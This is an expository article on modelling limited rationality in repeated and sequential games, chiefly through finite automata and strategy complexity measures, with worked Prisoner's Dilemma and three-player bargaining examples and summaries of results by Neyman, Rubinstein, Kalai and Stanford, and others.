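# Finite automata and level-k reasoning as models of limited rationality in repeated and sequential games

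## Repeated and sequential games, and two limits on the people who play them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on both their own choices and those of others. Its standard models assume that players can carry out any plan, however many contingencies it covers, and can reason about one another ("she expects me to expect her to...") to any depth. Nobody has either ability in full, and since the 1980s economists have built models that drop one assumption or the other. In one family, a finite automaton, which is a simple abstract machine, carries out each player's strategy, and the modeller limits the machine's size or penalizes larger machines. In the other family, which includes level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players reason only a few steps about what others will do. These limits matter most in games with more than one move, because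 plans there can become enormous and the textbook solution often requires reasoning backward from the end of the game.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

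| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' choices. Defection is the best reply to both cooperation (5 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, even though both would get 3 if they both cooperated.

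### Subgames and backward induction

In a sequential game, players move one after another and see at least some of the earlier moves. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player does after every possible history of play, including histories that would never occur if the player followed the plan.

Plans for those unreached histories can include threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. Suppose Ann can stop, which gives her 1 and Bob 5, or go on, in which case Bob chooses whether they each get 3 or 0. If Bob plans to choose 0, Ann's best reply is to stop. Because she stops, Bob gets 5 whatever he plans, so his plan is also a best reply. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though Bob would do better to choose 3 if Ann went on.

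Reinhard Selten's remedy was to require equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point on, when everyone knows what has happened so far. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Bob's threat fails this test in the subgame that begins after Ann goes on, because carrying it out would give him 0 instead of 3. In a finite game, such an equilibrium is usually found by backward induction, which solves the game from its last move to its first. Bob would choose 3, so Ann goes on, and each gets 3.

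### A known last round

In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, again and again, and after each round everyone sees what the others did. A supergame is one complete play from the first round to the last. Repetition seems to offer a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects in one round can expect punishment later.

Backward induction rules out cooperation if the players know when the game will end. In a ten-round game, both defect in round ten because no later round can be affected. Nothing that happens in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine, and so on back to round one. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, shows that this conclusion doesn't depend on subgame perfection, since every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated dilemma produces defection throughout. Suppose a pair of plans leads to some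 cooperation. A player who cooperates in the last round where anyone does could gain at least 1 by defecting there instead. If that player then keeps defecting, the other can't punish them, because each later round already gave them only 1 and a player who defects never gets less than 1.

People do not behave like this. Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, starts from the same mismatch between theory and experiment.

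### No known last round

The analysis changes if the players never know whether a round is the last. Let δ, with 0 < δ < 1, be the probability that another round follows. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). (δ can also measure patience, with a payoff one round away worth δ times as much as the same payoff now; the calculations are the same.) The chapter *Repeated Games* uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for two firms that bid high or low on a series of projects, each followed by another with probability δ.

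Suppose both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. After a defection, neither player gains by deviating, because cooperating against a permanent defector yields 0 instead of 1. So for these values of δ, two grim triggers form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Slantchev reaches the same threshold with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium at δ = 1/2, when the game lasts only two rounds on average, but not in a game of exactly a hundred rounds.

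Slantchev also describes a "naïve" grim trigger that punishes only the other player's defections. It supports cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame-perfect, because a player who has just defected is supposed to go back to cooperating while the other punishes, but would do better to keep defecting.

Cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Bob cooperates and Ann defects. Ann averages 4 and Bob 1.5. If any departure from this cycle triggers permanent defection, Bob would fall to 1, so he accepts the arrangement, which is a subgame-perfect equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.85. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it, generalises this example. In the dilemma, if players are patient enough, some equilibrium supports practically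 any pair of average payoffs that a mixture of the four cells can produce, provided each player gets more than 1, the amount anyone can secure by always defecting. The proof uses the same method, with players cycling through cells in the right proportions and punishing any departure forever.

The theory makes a single prediction for games with a known end, but people do not play as it predicts. It rules out very little in games without a known end. The reason may be that it allows too many strategies, including some that no person could follow, and assumes more foresight than people have.

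### How fast plans multiply

The number of strategies gives some weight to that suspicion. Each round of the dilemma can end in four ways. In the two-round game, a strategy must fix an opening choice and a choice after each of the four possible first rounds, so MIT OpenCourseWare counts 2^5 = 32 strategies. A third round adds sixteen more histories. Every history that leaves something to play begins a subgame, so the three-round game has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 subgames, including the whole game. A strategy must choose between two actions at the start of each, so each player has 2^21 = 2,097,152 strategies. A payoff table with a row for each of one player's strategies and a column for each of the other's would have more than four trillion cells.

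Many of these plans lead to the same play against every opponent. If Ann's plan is to cooperate in round one, what it prescribes after she has defected in round one never affects play. Neyman merges plans that no opponent could tell apart and calls the results reduced strategies. A reduced strategy depends only on the other player's past moves, so three rounds leave 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations and 2^7 = 128 strategies. The exponent still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman points out that for a hundred rounds, the number of strategies written in decimal would have more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

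### Bounded rationality and automata

In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), Herbert Simon found no evidence that people perform the calculations that classical theories of choice require in situations of any complexity. He described human rationality as at best an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to what game-theoretical models imply, and he wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (2010) notes that the term "bounded rationality" first appeared in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*. The term now covers much more than Simon's proposal; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality.

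To turn the complaint into a model of repeated games, theorists needed a way to tell simple strategies from complicated ones. Robert Aumann suggested finite automata for this in *Survey of repeated games* (1981). Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) credits Aumann and mentions earlier unpublished notes in which Marschak and McGuire proposed automata for economics more generally.

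A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state. An output rule assigns an action to each state, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and what happened in the round. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the states "states of mind" and presents the automaton as an abstract description of how a player chooses an action, not as a machine that anyone builds.

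- **Always defect** has one state. Its output is defection, and every transition leads back to the same state.
- **Grim trigger** has two states, Friendly and Punishment, and starts in Friendly, where the output is cooperation. It stays there as long as both players cooperate. Any defection moves it to Punishment, where the output is defection and from which no transition leads out.
- **Tit-for-tat** also has two states, one that cooperates and one that defects, and starts in the cooperating one. After each round it moves to the state that matches the other player's last action, or stays put if it is already there.

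If a partner defects once and then returns to cooperation, the two-state machines for tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in the next round. Tit-for-tat then goes back to cooperating, while grim trigger never does. With the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, but the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect when δ is above 2/3. If one player defects by accident, tit-for-tat has the other retaliate, and the two then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0. The victim would do better to ignore the defection and collect 3 in every round.

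In Rubinstein's 1986 machines, the transition depends only on the other player's action. This is enough as long as players never deviate from their own plans, and these machines can carry out the naïve grim trigger. The full grim trigger also responds to a player's own defections, so a machine for it needs transitions that depend on both players' actions.

Finite automata cannot carry out every strategy. For example, no finite automaton can cooperate once, defect once, cooperate once, defect twice, cooperate once, defect three times and so on, because each longer run needs a new state. Even so, Rubinstein found that if players may choose any finite machine, with no penalty for its size, the range of equilibrium payoffs stays about as wide as in the folk theorem. Stronger predictions need either a bound on the number of states, which was Neyman's approach, or a payoff penalty for each state,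 which was Rubinstein's. According to *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991), the two developed their models independently.

### Carrying out a plan and working one out

Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and studies only the former. Rubinstein likewise studies how hard a rule of behaviour is to operate and leaves aside how hard it is to compute the best one. So a player in an automaton model may be able to run only a two-state machine and still have compared every two-state machine against every machine the opponent might use. In level-k models, by contrast, the player can carry out any plan but forms a belief about the others in a fixed number of steps, typically by assuming that they reason one step less.

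In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that takes more reasoning to find can need a smaller machine to carry out. Against an opponent who plays grim trigger and ignores the end of the game, the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Finding it takes one step of reasoning, but the machine needs ten states to count the rounds, nine that cooperate and one that defects. The best reply to that player is to defect from round nine onward, which takes a second step of reasoning and nine states. Each further step moves the first defection one round earlier and removes one state. After ten steps the player always defects, which takes only one state.

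## Counting a strategy's states and a game's subgames

Drawing an automaton that carries out a strategy shows that its number of states is enough, but a smaller automaton might also work. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) gives a way to find the smallest number without drawing an automaton. After any history h, the actions that a strategy σ prescribes for every way the game could continue form a strategy themselves, the induced strategy σ|h. Kalai and Stanford define the complexity of σ as the number of different strategies it induces across all subgames. They observe that this equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that carries out σ.

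### Why the two numbers are equal

After any history, the later behavior of an automaton that carries out σ depends only on its current state and on what happens next. If two histories h and h′ leave it in the same state, it behaves identically after both, so σ|h = σ|h′. Histories that induce different strategies must therefore leave it in different states, so the automaton has at least as many states as σ has induced strategies.

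A machine with exactly that many states also exists. Its states are the induced strategies themselves, and it starts in σ. In state σ|h it plays the action that σ|h prescribes for its first round. If the players then choose the actions a, it moves to σ|ha, where ha is the history h followed by a. Two histories that share a state also lead to the same next state after the same a, because σ|ha is what σ|h prescribes once a has happened. So after every history h the machine is in state σ|h, and it plays what σ plays.

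A player can group together all histories after which the strategy continues in the same way, and needs to remember only which group the current history belongs to.

Neyman's version of this result, for reduced strategies, counts only histories that the player's own plan allows, so it can give a smaller number. For example, the plan "cooperate, but if I ever defect, defect forever after" has two induced strategies under Kalai and Stanford's definition, because some subgames begin after the player has defected by mistake. It has only one under Neyman's, because a player who follows the plan never defects, which makes the plan indistinguishable from always cooperating.

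### Counting some familiar strategies

The machines given earlier for always defect (one state), grim trigger (two states) and tit-for-tat (two states) are as small as possible. Always defect induces only itself. Grim trigger induces itself until someone defects, and the always-defect strategy from then on. Tit-for-tat induces itself after the other player cooperates. After the other player defects, it induces the same rule with defection as the opening move.

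**Tit-for-two-tats** defects only when the other player has defected in both of the last two rounds. It induces three strategies:

- At the start, or after the other cooperates, it cooperates now and will cooperate again next round whatever the other does.
- After a single defection, it cooperates now but will defect next round if the other defects again.
- After two or more defections in a row, it defects now and returns to its starting state once the other cooperates.

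The first two both begin with cooperation, so the current action alone does not reveal the difference between them. The size is 3.

**Cooperate until round T, then defect** has size T, because each number of cooperative rounds remaining gives a different induced strategy. The ten-state counting machine from the ten-round dilemma is the case T = 10. If the other player always cooperated, a machine with fewer than T states would have to repeat a state within the first T rounds. It would then loop forever through states that all cooperate, and never defect.

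Counting rounds of punishment adds states to a strategy, but making the punishment more severe does not by itself. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes a machine that answers a defection with three rounds of defection and then forgives. It needs at least four states, one for cooperation and one for each round of punishment. Grim trigger, which punishes forever, needs only two.

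A machine's size can't be inferred from its moves alone. Rubinstein pits the four-state punisher against a two-state machine that starts by cooperating, defects once the other has cooperated, and goes back to cooperating once the other has defected. The two-state machine ends up repeating five moves: cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, cooperate. On its own, a two-state machine could only produce a pattern that repeats every one or two rounds, so the longer pattern depends on the other machine's moves. Neyman's general bound is that play between two automata settles into a cycle no longer than the product of their sizes, which is eight in this case. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, show that two machines with m states each can together produce a large share of all sequences with periods up to the order of m log m, while one machine alone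 can't exceed period m.

### What the definition implies for equilibrium

Kalai and Stanford apply their measure to infinitely repeated games with discounting. They first show that strategies of finite complexity can approximate the payoffs of every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The approximating strategies form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, meaning no player could gain more than a small ε by deviating in any subgame.

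A sketch shows why finitely many states are enough. Equilibrium payoffs lie in a bounded region, which can be divided into finitely many small cells. Each cell that contains an equilibrium payoff becomes a state, and one equilibrium with payoffs in that cell is assigned to it. In each state, the players make the opening moves of the assigned equilibrium, then move to the state whose cell contains the payoffs that this equilibrium would give them from the next round on. Each change of state introduces a small error because the new state's equilibrium gives slightly different payoffs from those, but discounting keeps the sum of the errors small. A smaller ε requires smaller cells and hence more states, but the number stays finite. This fits Rubinstein's finding that restricting players to finite machines of any size leaves the folk theorem about as permissive as before.

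In the second result, Kalai and Stanford find that no player's complexity exceeds the product of the opponents' complexities in any subgame-perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in the discount factor. If the opponents use machines of 2 and 3 states, the player's strategy has at most 6 states. The result holds for generic stage games, meaning all but exceptional ones in which payoffs happen to line up.

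The reason is roughly that the opponents' machines can be in only six combinations of states, and the combination determines everything the player will face from then on. A seventh state would mean that the player sometimes continues in two different ways when facing the same future. Both would have to be best replies, and the generic condition rules out such ties. With two players, neither one's complexity can exceed the other's, so the two must be equal. Kalai and Stanford similarly prove that a player's memory can't exceed the longest memory among the opponents.

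Subgame perfection matters here. Always cooperating is a best reply to grim trigger if the players are patient enough, even though it has only one state and grim trigger has more. But the two strategies are not a subgame-perfect pair, because after a defection the grim player defects forever, and cooperating is then no longer a best reply.

### Many subgames, few states

All this concerns the complexity of a strategy, which is different from the complexity of a game. It's tempting to infer one from the other because Kalai and Stanford's definition of a strategy's complexity refers to subgames.

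The three-round dilemma has 21 subgames. With T rounds, it has 1 + 4 + ... + 4^(T−1) = (4^T − 1)/3 subgames, which is 349,525 for ten rounds. The strategy of always defecting prescribes the same action in every subgame, so it needs only one state.

The number of subgames limits how many states a strategy needs, since a strategy can't induce more distinct strategies than there are subgames. But this limit is very loose. If we ignore histories in which a player has departed from their own plan, the player has only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 situations to plan for in the ten-round dilemma. Merging situations that have the same continuation strategy reduces the number of states further. The last round accounts for 512 situations, but it allows only two actions, so two states cover them all. With two rounds left, there are 256 situations but only eight possible reduced strategies. With three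 rounds left, there are 128 situations and 128 reduced strategies. Each earlier round has fewer situations than strategies, and these rounds have 127 situations in total. Any plan for the ten-round game therefore needs at most 127 + 128 + 8 + 2 = 265 states.

That calculation assumes the machine could keep running after round ten if the game didn't stop. Neyman treats finite games this way, by limiting the automata the players may use. Kalai and Stanford's definition doesn't apply as directly to finite games. In an infinitely repeated game every subgame is a copy of the whole game, so we can ask whether two induced strategies are the same. In a ten-round game, always defecting for six more rounds and always defecting for five are strictly speaking plans for different games, so a literal count would give always defect ten induced strategies, although its machine has one state.

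One might try to repair the link by counting equivalent subgames only once. Payoffs already earned don't affect what a player should do next, so the ten-round dilemma then has ten subgames instead of 349,525, one for each number of rounds left. The new count is an upper limit on the number of states needed by a stationary strategy, which acts the same way in all equivalent subgames. In the ten-round dilemma, such a strategy can depend only on the round, so it needs at most ten states.

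A strategy that is not stationary can have more states than the game has distinct subgames. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many subgames, but they are all equivalent and merge into one. Its stationary strategies, always cooperate and always defect, need one state each. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger need a second state because they respond to past actions even when the remaining game is the same. Merging subgames therefore removes the distinctions between histories that cooperation in repeated games depends on.

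### Are more bargaining rounds more complex?

This matters when reading experiments that make a game longer and describe the result as more complex. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran games in which three players divide a prize. In each round, one player proposes a division, which passes if at least two of the three vote for it. If no proposal passes in any round, the players receive fixed default payoffs. The experiment varied the maximum number of rounds from one to three, and offers were more equal in the longer games. Agranov and colleagues measure complexity by the number of rounds, which they call "ordinally equivalent to the number of subgames", and conclude that this is consistent with the measure used in work on finite automata.

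Whether a game with more rounds also has more subgames depends on which offers players may make. In the theoretical model, players may propose any division of a dollar, and each possible offer starts a separate subgame with the vote on that offer. A single round therefore has infinitely many subgames, and adding rounds doesn't produce a larger infinity, so counting subgames can't rank the games in that model.

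In a laboratory the numbers are finite. Some treatments used a prize of 240 points, which three people can divide into whole points in 29,161 ways. The one-round game then has 29,162 subgames, counting the game itself and one that starts at the vote on each possible proposal. A proposal fails if none or only one of the three votes for it. Players see the votes, so each proposal can fail in four distinct ways, and round two can begin after 116,644 different histories. If the order of proposers and the prize stay fixed, two rounds give about 3.4 billion subgames and three rounds almost 400 trillion.

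More rounds therefore mean more subgames, as long as the unit of account stays the same. But the unit affects the count more than it should. If the prize were 24 points, the three-round game would have about 550 million subgames, fewer than the two-round game with 240 points, yet hardly anyone would call the two-round game harder for that reason.

Merging equivalent subgames removes this oddity. Once a proposal has failed, its terms and the votes on it do not affect what anyone can still get, and strategies ignore both in the equilibria that Agranov and colleagues study. If the order of proposers is known, every failure in round one then leads to the same two-round game. Counted this way, each round has only one distinct start, and the ordinal claim holds without any need to consider points.

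The further step to automata doesn't follow, as an example from the same paper shows. Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar over at most three rounds. Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third, and everyone knows this. The default payoffs are 10 cents for Alice, 20 for Bob and 30 for Carol, and a player who is indifferent votes yes.

Backward induction starts in round three, where Carol needs one more vote. Alice's is the cheapest, so Carol offers Alice 10 cents and keeps 90. Bob can therefore also buy Alice's vote for 10 cents in round two and keep 90. Carol would get nothing if the game reached round two, so in round one she will vote for a proposal that gives her nothing, and Alice takes the whole dollar. The table gives the smallest share, in cents, that each player should accept in each round.

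| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Bob** | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 90 | 30 |

Here, each state of a machine prescribes a plan for a whole round, covering what the player proposes if it is their turn and what they accept if it is not. Rubinstein does much the same for repeated games whose stage game is sequential. Alice's machine needs one state, in which she asks for everything when she proposes and accepts 10 cents or more when she responds. Bob and Carol must change the share they accept from one round to the next, so their machines need three states each. All three players face the same game with the same subgames.

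Even the counts of three depend on how a state is defined. If a state's response can depend on who is proposing, Bob can follow a single rule under which he accepts 90 cents from Alice, 20 from Carol and anything from himself, and Carol can follow a similar rule. Every player's equilibrium strategy in the three-round game then has one state, as in a one-round game.

The two counts are consistent only in that additional rounds raise the maximum size of a stationary strategy. The added rounds mostly require Alice to reason. She has to work out what Carol would do in round three and what Bob would do in round two before she can see that Carol, who has the highest default payoff, would accept the smallest offer. Once she knows this, the plan is easy to carry out.

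### Other measures of a plan

Counting states is one of several ways to measure a strategy's complexity. The machine model's conclusions are sensitive to the measure chosen, which Rubinstein considers a merit because the measure should reflect what a player finds difficult in the particular situation.

One alternative is to count the **transitions**, the arrows in a drawing of the machine. A state has one arrow if it leads to the same next state whatever the other player does, and two if it can lead to two different states. Arrows beyond one per state represent the work of watching the other player. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram studied players who care first about payoffs, then about the number of states, then about the number of arrows. This small addition removes cooperation from the equilibria of the dilemma, as a later section explains.

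Another alternative is the **length of recall**, the number of past rounds on which the current action depends. Ben-Porath notes that Ehud Lehrer used this measure and obtained results similar to those for automata. Bavly and Peretz (2019) describe finite automata and bounded recall as the two most common models of bounded complexity in repeated games. Both limit memory, but they can rank strategies quite differently. The table below counts reduced strategies, with recall covering both players' moves.

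| Strategy | States | Transitions | Rounds of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Cooperate until the other has defected twice in all, then defect forever | 3 | 5 | no limit is enough |
| Cooperate until round T, then defect | T | T | T − 1 |

With T = 3, the plan in the last row has more states than tit-for-tat but fewer transitions, because it doesn't depend on the other player's actions.

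Grim trigger needs only one round of recall because a player who has started to punish can see their own defection in the previous round and continue. One round is not enough for the full strategy, which subgame perfection requires. If someone defected long ago and both players have since cooperated by mistake, grim trigger still prescribes defection, but a player who recalls only the last round cannot know this.

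No fixed length of recall is enough for the plan that forgives exactly one defection, because its player keeps cooperating after the first defection, which may be arbitrarily far in the past when the second one comes. A machine can track the first defection by moving to a new state and staying there until the second. But a strategy can also need fewer rounds of recall than states. "Do what the other player did ten rounds ago", with cooperation in the first ten rounds, takes ten rounds of recall. A machine for it needs 2^10 = 1,024 states, one for each possible sequence of the other player's last ten moves, since each sequence leads to a different series of replies.

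That last plan is also easy to describe, which suggests measuring a strategy by its **program length**. Neyman and Okada (2009), in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, mention two versions. One is the number of bits that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) with limited tape needs to carry out the strategy. The other is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Counting adds little to either measure. "Cooperate for 999,999 rounds, then defect" needs a million states but only a few lines of code. Separating single cooperations by ever longer runs of defection, which no finite automaton can do, also takes only a short program.

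Most strategies cannot be described so briefly. Neyman and Okada point out that encoding most of the strategies in a set of K takes close to log K bits. For example, there are 2^1000 ways to fix one's moves in advance for a thousand rounds, and nearly all of them take about a thousand bits to write down.

A modeller can also attach a cost directly to each strategy, without choosing a particular measure of complexity, as Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai do in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*. The cost may be computational or of any other kind. This covers all the measures above as special cases, but it leaves open which costs real players bear.

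All of the limits so far stay fixed during play. Neyman and Okada propose letting them change over time, since firms and governments acquire better means of handling information. They measure a player's possibilities by the number of available strategies that differ within the first t rounds. If a player can use any automaton up to a fixed size, that number eventually stops growing. With no restriction, it grows as a double exponential. One of their examples, adapted to the prisoner's dilemma, is the family of plans "cooperate until the other has defected more than k times, then defect", with one plan for every whole number k. Each plan needs k + 2 states, so no fixed bound on size admits them all. Yet only t of them differ within the first t rounds, because the other player can't defect often enough in that time to exceed a large k, so the number of available strategies grows very slowly.

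Neyman and Okada's main application concerns recall that lengthens as the game goes on. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match. A player whose choices are predictable loses every round against an opponent who works them out, while a player who randomises evenly breaks even on average. Neyman and Okada consider a player whose recall at round t is limited, facing an opponent who remembers everything. If the recall stays below a certain constant times log t, the player can guarantee nothing better than losing every round. If it stays above a larger constant times log t, the player can guarantee breaking even.

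The logarithm comes from the number of different pasts a player can tell apart. A window of k rounds can hold 4^k different records of play. When t is much larger than 4^k, records recur, and a plan that depends only on the window must repeat its earlier action each time, which an opponent with full recall can exploit. Ten rounds of recall allow about a million records, so, ignoring constants, a player who remembers about ten rounds can stay unpredictable for about a million.

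## Cooperation when automata are limited in size

Neyman's models put a fixed limit on the number of states in each player's machine. The players still maximize their payoffs and know when the game ends, but they choose from a smaller set of machines. In the finitely repeated dilemma, this limit can restore cooperation, because backward induction starts from a defection in the last round and a machine needs many states to distinguish that round from the earlier ones.

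### Counting to the last round

Suppose the dilemma lasts T rounds, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 3T each. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, can Ann earn more than 3T?

Each time Ann starts to defect, she gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every further round of defection. If she returns to cooperation before the game ends, she also gets 0 in one round while Bob retaliates. Defecting once and then returning therefore gives her 5 + 0 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3, and longer spells of defection lose more. If she defects until the end, she avoids the round with 0. Defecting in the last two rounds gives her 5 + 1, the same as cooperating, and starting earlier is worse. Defecting only in the last round gives her 5 instead of 3. Ann's best reply is therefore to cooperate for T − 1 rounds and then defect, for a total of 3T + 2.

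The counting plan from the previous section takes T states, because a smaller machine would loop through its cooperative states and never defect.

According to the University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity*, tit-for-tat against itself is therefore always an equilibrium if the limit is between 2 and T − 1 states. That holds if the payoff from defecting against a cooperator is 4. If it is 5, as here, a smaller machine can also beat tit-for-tat. In a ten-round game, Ann can cooperate for three rounds, defect in round four, accept Bob's retaliation in round five, cooperate in rounds six to nine and defect in round ten. The early defection lowers her total by 1 and the final one raises it by 2, so she earns 31 instead of 30. Her machine needs only five states, one that defects and four that cooperate, because Bob's retaliation restarts the count and the same four states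 are used in both halves of the game. This strategy takes about half as many states as there are rounds, so in ten rounds two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium only if the limit is four states or fewer.

Grim trigger removes this opportunity because it never returns to cooperation. The only profitable deviation is to defect only in the last round, which takes T states. Two grim triggers therefore form a Nash equilibrium for every state limit from 2 to T − 1. For example, two players limited to 99 states can cooperate in all 100 rounds of a game, even though both know when it ends.

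Limiting one player's automaton is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose the game has ten rounds, Ann may use at most seven states, and Bob may use any number. Ann plays tit-for-tat. Bob cooperates through round nine and defects in round ten, but if Ann defects earlier, he defects in every round after that. Bob earns 32, the most anyone can get against tit-for-tat, and Ann earns 27. She would earn more by defecting in round nine, just before Bob does, but that takes nine states. With seven, the latest she can start defecting is round seven, which would earn her 26. Backward induction therefore stops at its second step, because Ann can work out that she should defect in round nine but doesn't have enough states to do it.

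All of this assumes that a player must use the machine's states to count rounds. Neyman mentions a variant, the time-dependent automaton, whose action can depend on the round number as well as the state. Such a machine needs only one state to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The counting argument is therefore weak when players can look up which round they are in.

### Limits larger than the game

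None of the equilibria between two limited players remains an equilibrium once both players may use T states. Any two given machines always produce the same sequence of play, and a machine with T states can produce any sequence of T moves. The last player to cooperate can therefore again gain by defecting from that round on.

Neyman avoided this problem with mixed strategies. Before play begins, each player randomly draws a machine from a list, with probabilities the other player knows, and the machine then plays deterministically. To gain by deviating, a player needs a machine that earns more on average against the whole list. Counting to the last round while responding correctly to every machine on the list can take far more than T states.

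Neyman published the result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For every positive whole number k, there is a length T₀ such that every dilemma of T ≥ T₀ rounds has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation, provided both limits are between T^(1/k) and T^k states. For k = 2 and ten thousand rounds, the limits can be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states, and each player averages at least 2.5. For k = 10, the limits can be anywhere from 3 to 10^40 states, and the average is at least 2.9. Both examples assume that ten thousand rounds is at least T₀, but the theorem does not give the value of T₀.

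It may seem odd that players with 100 million states can't exploit a known last round. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved a stronger version in 1994, and the University of Illinois slides outline their method, which is to fill up the other player's memory:

1. Each player opens with a string of d moves, drawn at random, which serves as a "business card".
2. Over the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the cards have caused.
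3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They prove that they remember both cards by playing a string that combines the two, and then return to step 3.

Any departure from this routine brings defection for the rest of the game.

This works because Ann has to remember Bob's card through every cooperative stretch, and her machine's only memory is its state. It needs a separate set of states, covering the whole stretch, for each card Bob might have played. There are 1,024 possible ten-move cards, so if steps 3 and 4 together last 1,000 rounds, her machine needs roughly a million states.

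Suppose the limit is a million states and the game lasts about 10,000 rounds, or ten repetitions. To defect in the last round against one particular card, Ann must tell the tenth repetition from the other nine, which takes ten copies of the states for that card instead of one. She must give up nine other cards to make room. She gains 2 points if Bob holds the card she has prepared for. If he holds one of the nine, she fails the first test and gets at most about 1 point per round instead of 3 for nine-tenths of the game. All the cards are equally likely, so she loses on average. The full proof also has to rule out cleverer ways of saving states. The cards and tests take up only about 120 of the 10,000 rounds, so both players average close to 3 points per round.

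Doubling the limit on the number of states lets the players add one move to each card, so the length of a card grows only with the logarithm of the limit. The cards remain a small part of the game unless the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's exact condition. If at least one player has fewer than 2^(cT) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), then every sufficiently long game has an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε. For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 190 states in a game of 1,000 rounds and about 6 × 10^22 in a game of 10,000. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also showed that if both players have at least 2^(T−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For ten rounds, that is 512 states. Since 265 states are enough for any plan in the ten-round dilemma,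 a limit of 512 rules out no plan. Neither result covers the sizes in between.

*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Neyman 1998) extends the analysis to other two-person games and to payoffs other than those of full cooperation. If one of the two limits on automaton size grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game, and neither limit is too small, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the full set that the folk theorem allows. In the dilemma this set includes the unequal arrangement in which Ann averages 4 and Bob 1.5. Limiting the size of automata therefore explains how cooperation is possible in a game with a known end, but it leaves the theory with almost no prediction where it previously had a single one.

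Eitan Zemel's *Small talk and cooperation* (1989) adds a communication channel to the model. Messages can replace the business cards, since remembering them also uses up states, and players can send them without giving up a round of cooperation. Megiddo and Wigderson's *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (1986) replaces finite automata with Turing machines. One reason to do so is that finite automata can't carry out some very simple rules. Chen, Tang and Wang's *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* (2017) gives the example of defecting whenever the other player has defected more often than cooperated. A Turing machine can carry out this rule by keeping a running count on its tape, without a new state for each round. To recognise the last round, however, its program must contain the number of rounds, T, in some form, which takes about twenty bits for most values of T around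 a million. A limit on the machine's states can therefore still prevent it from recognising the last round, but the limit has to be much tighter than for a finite automaton.

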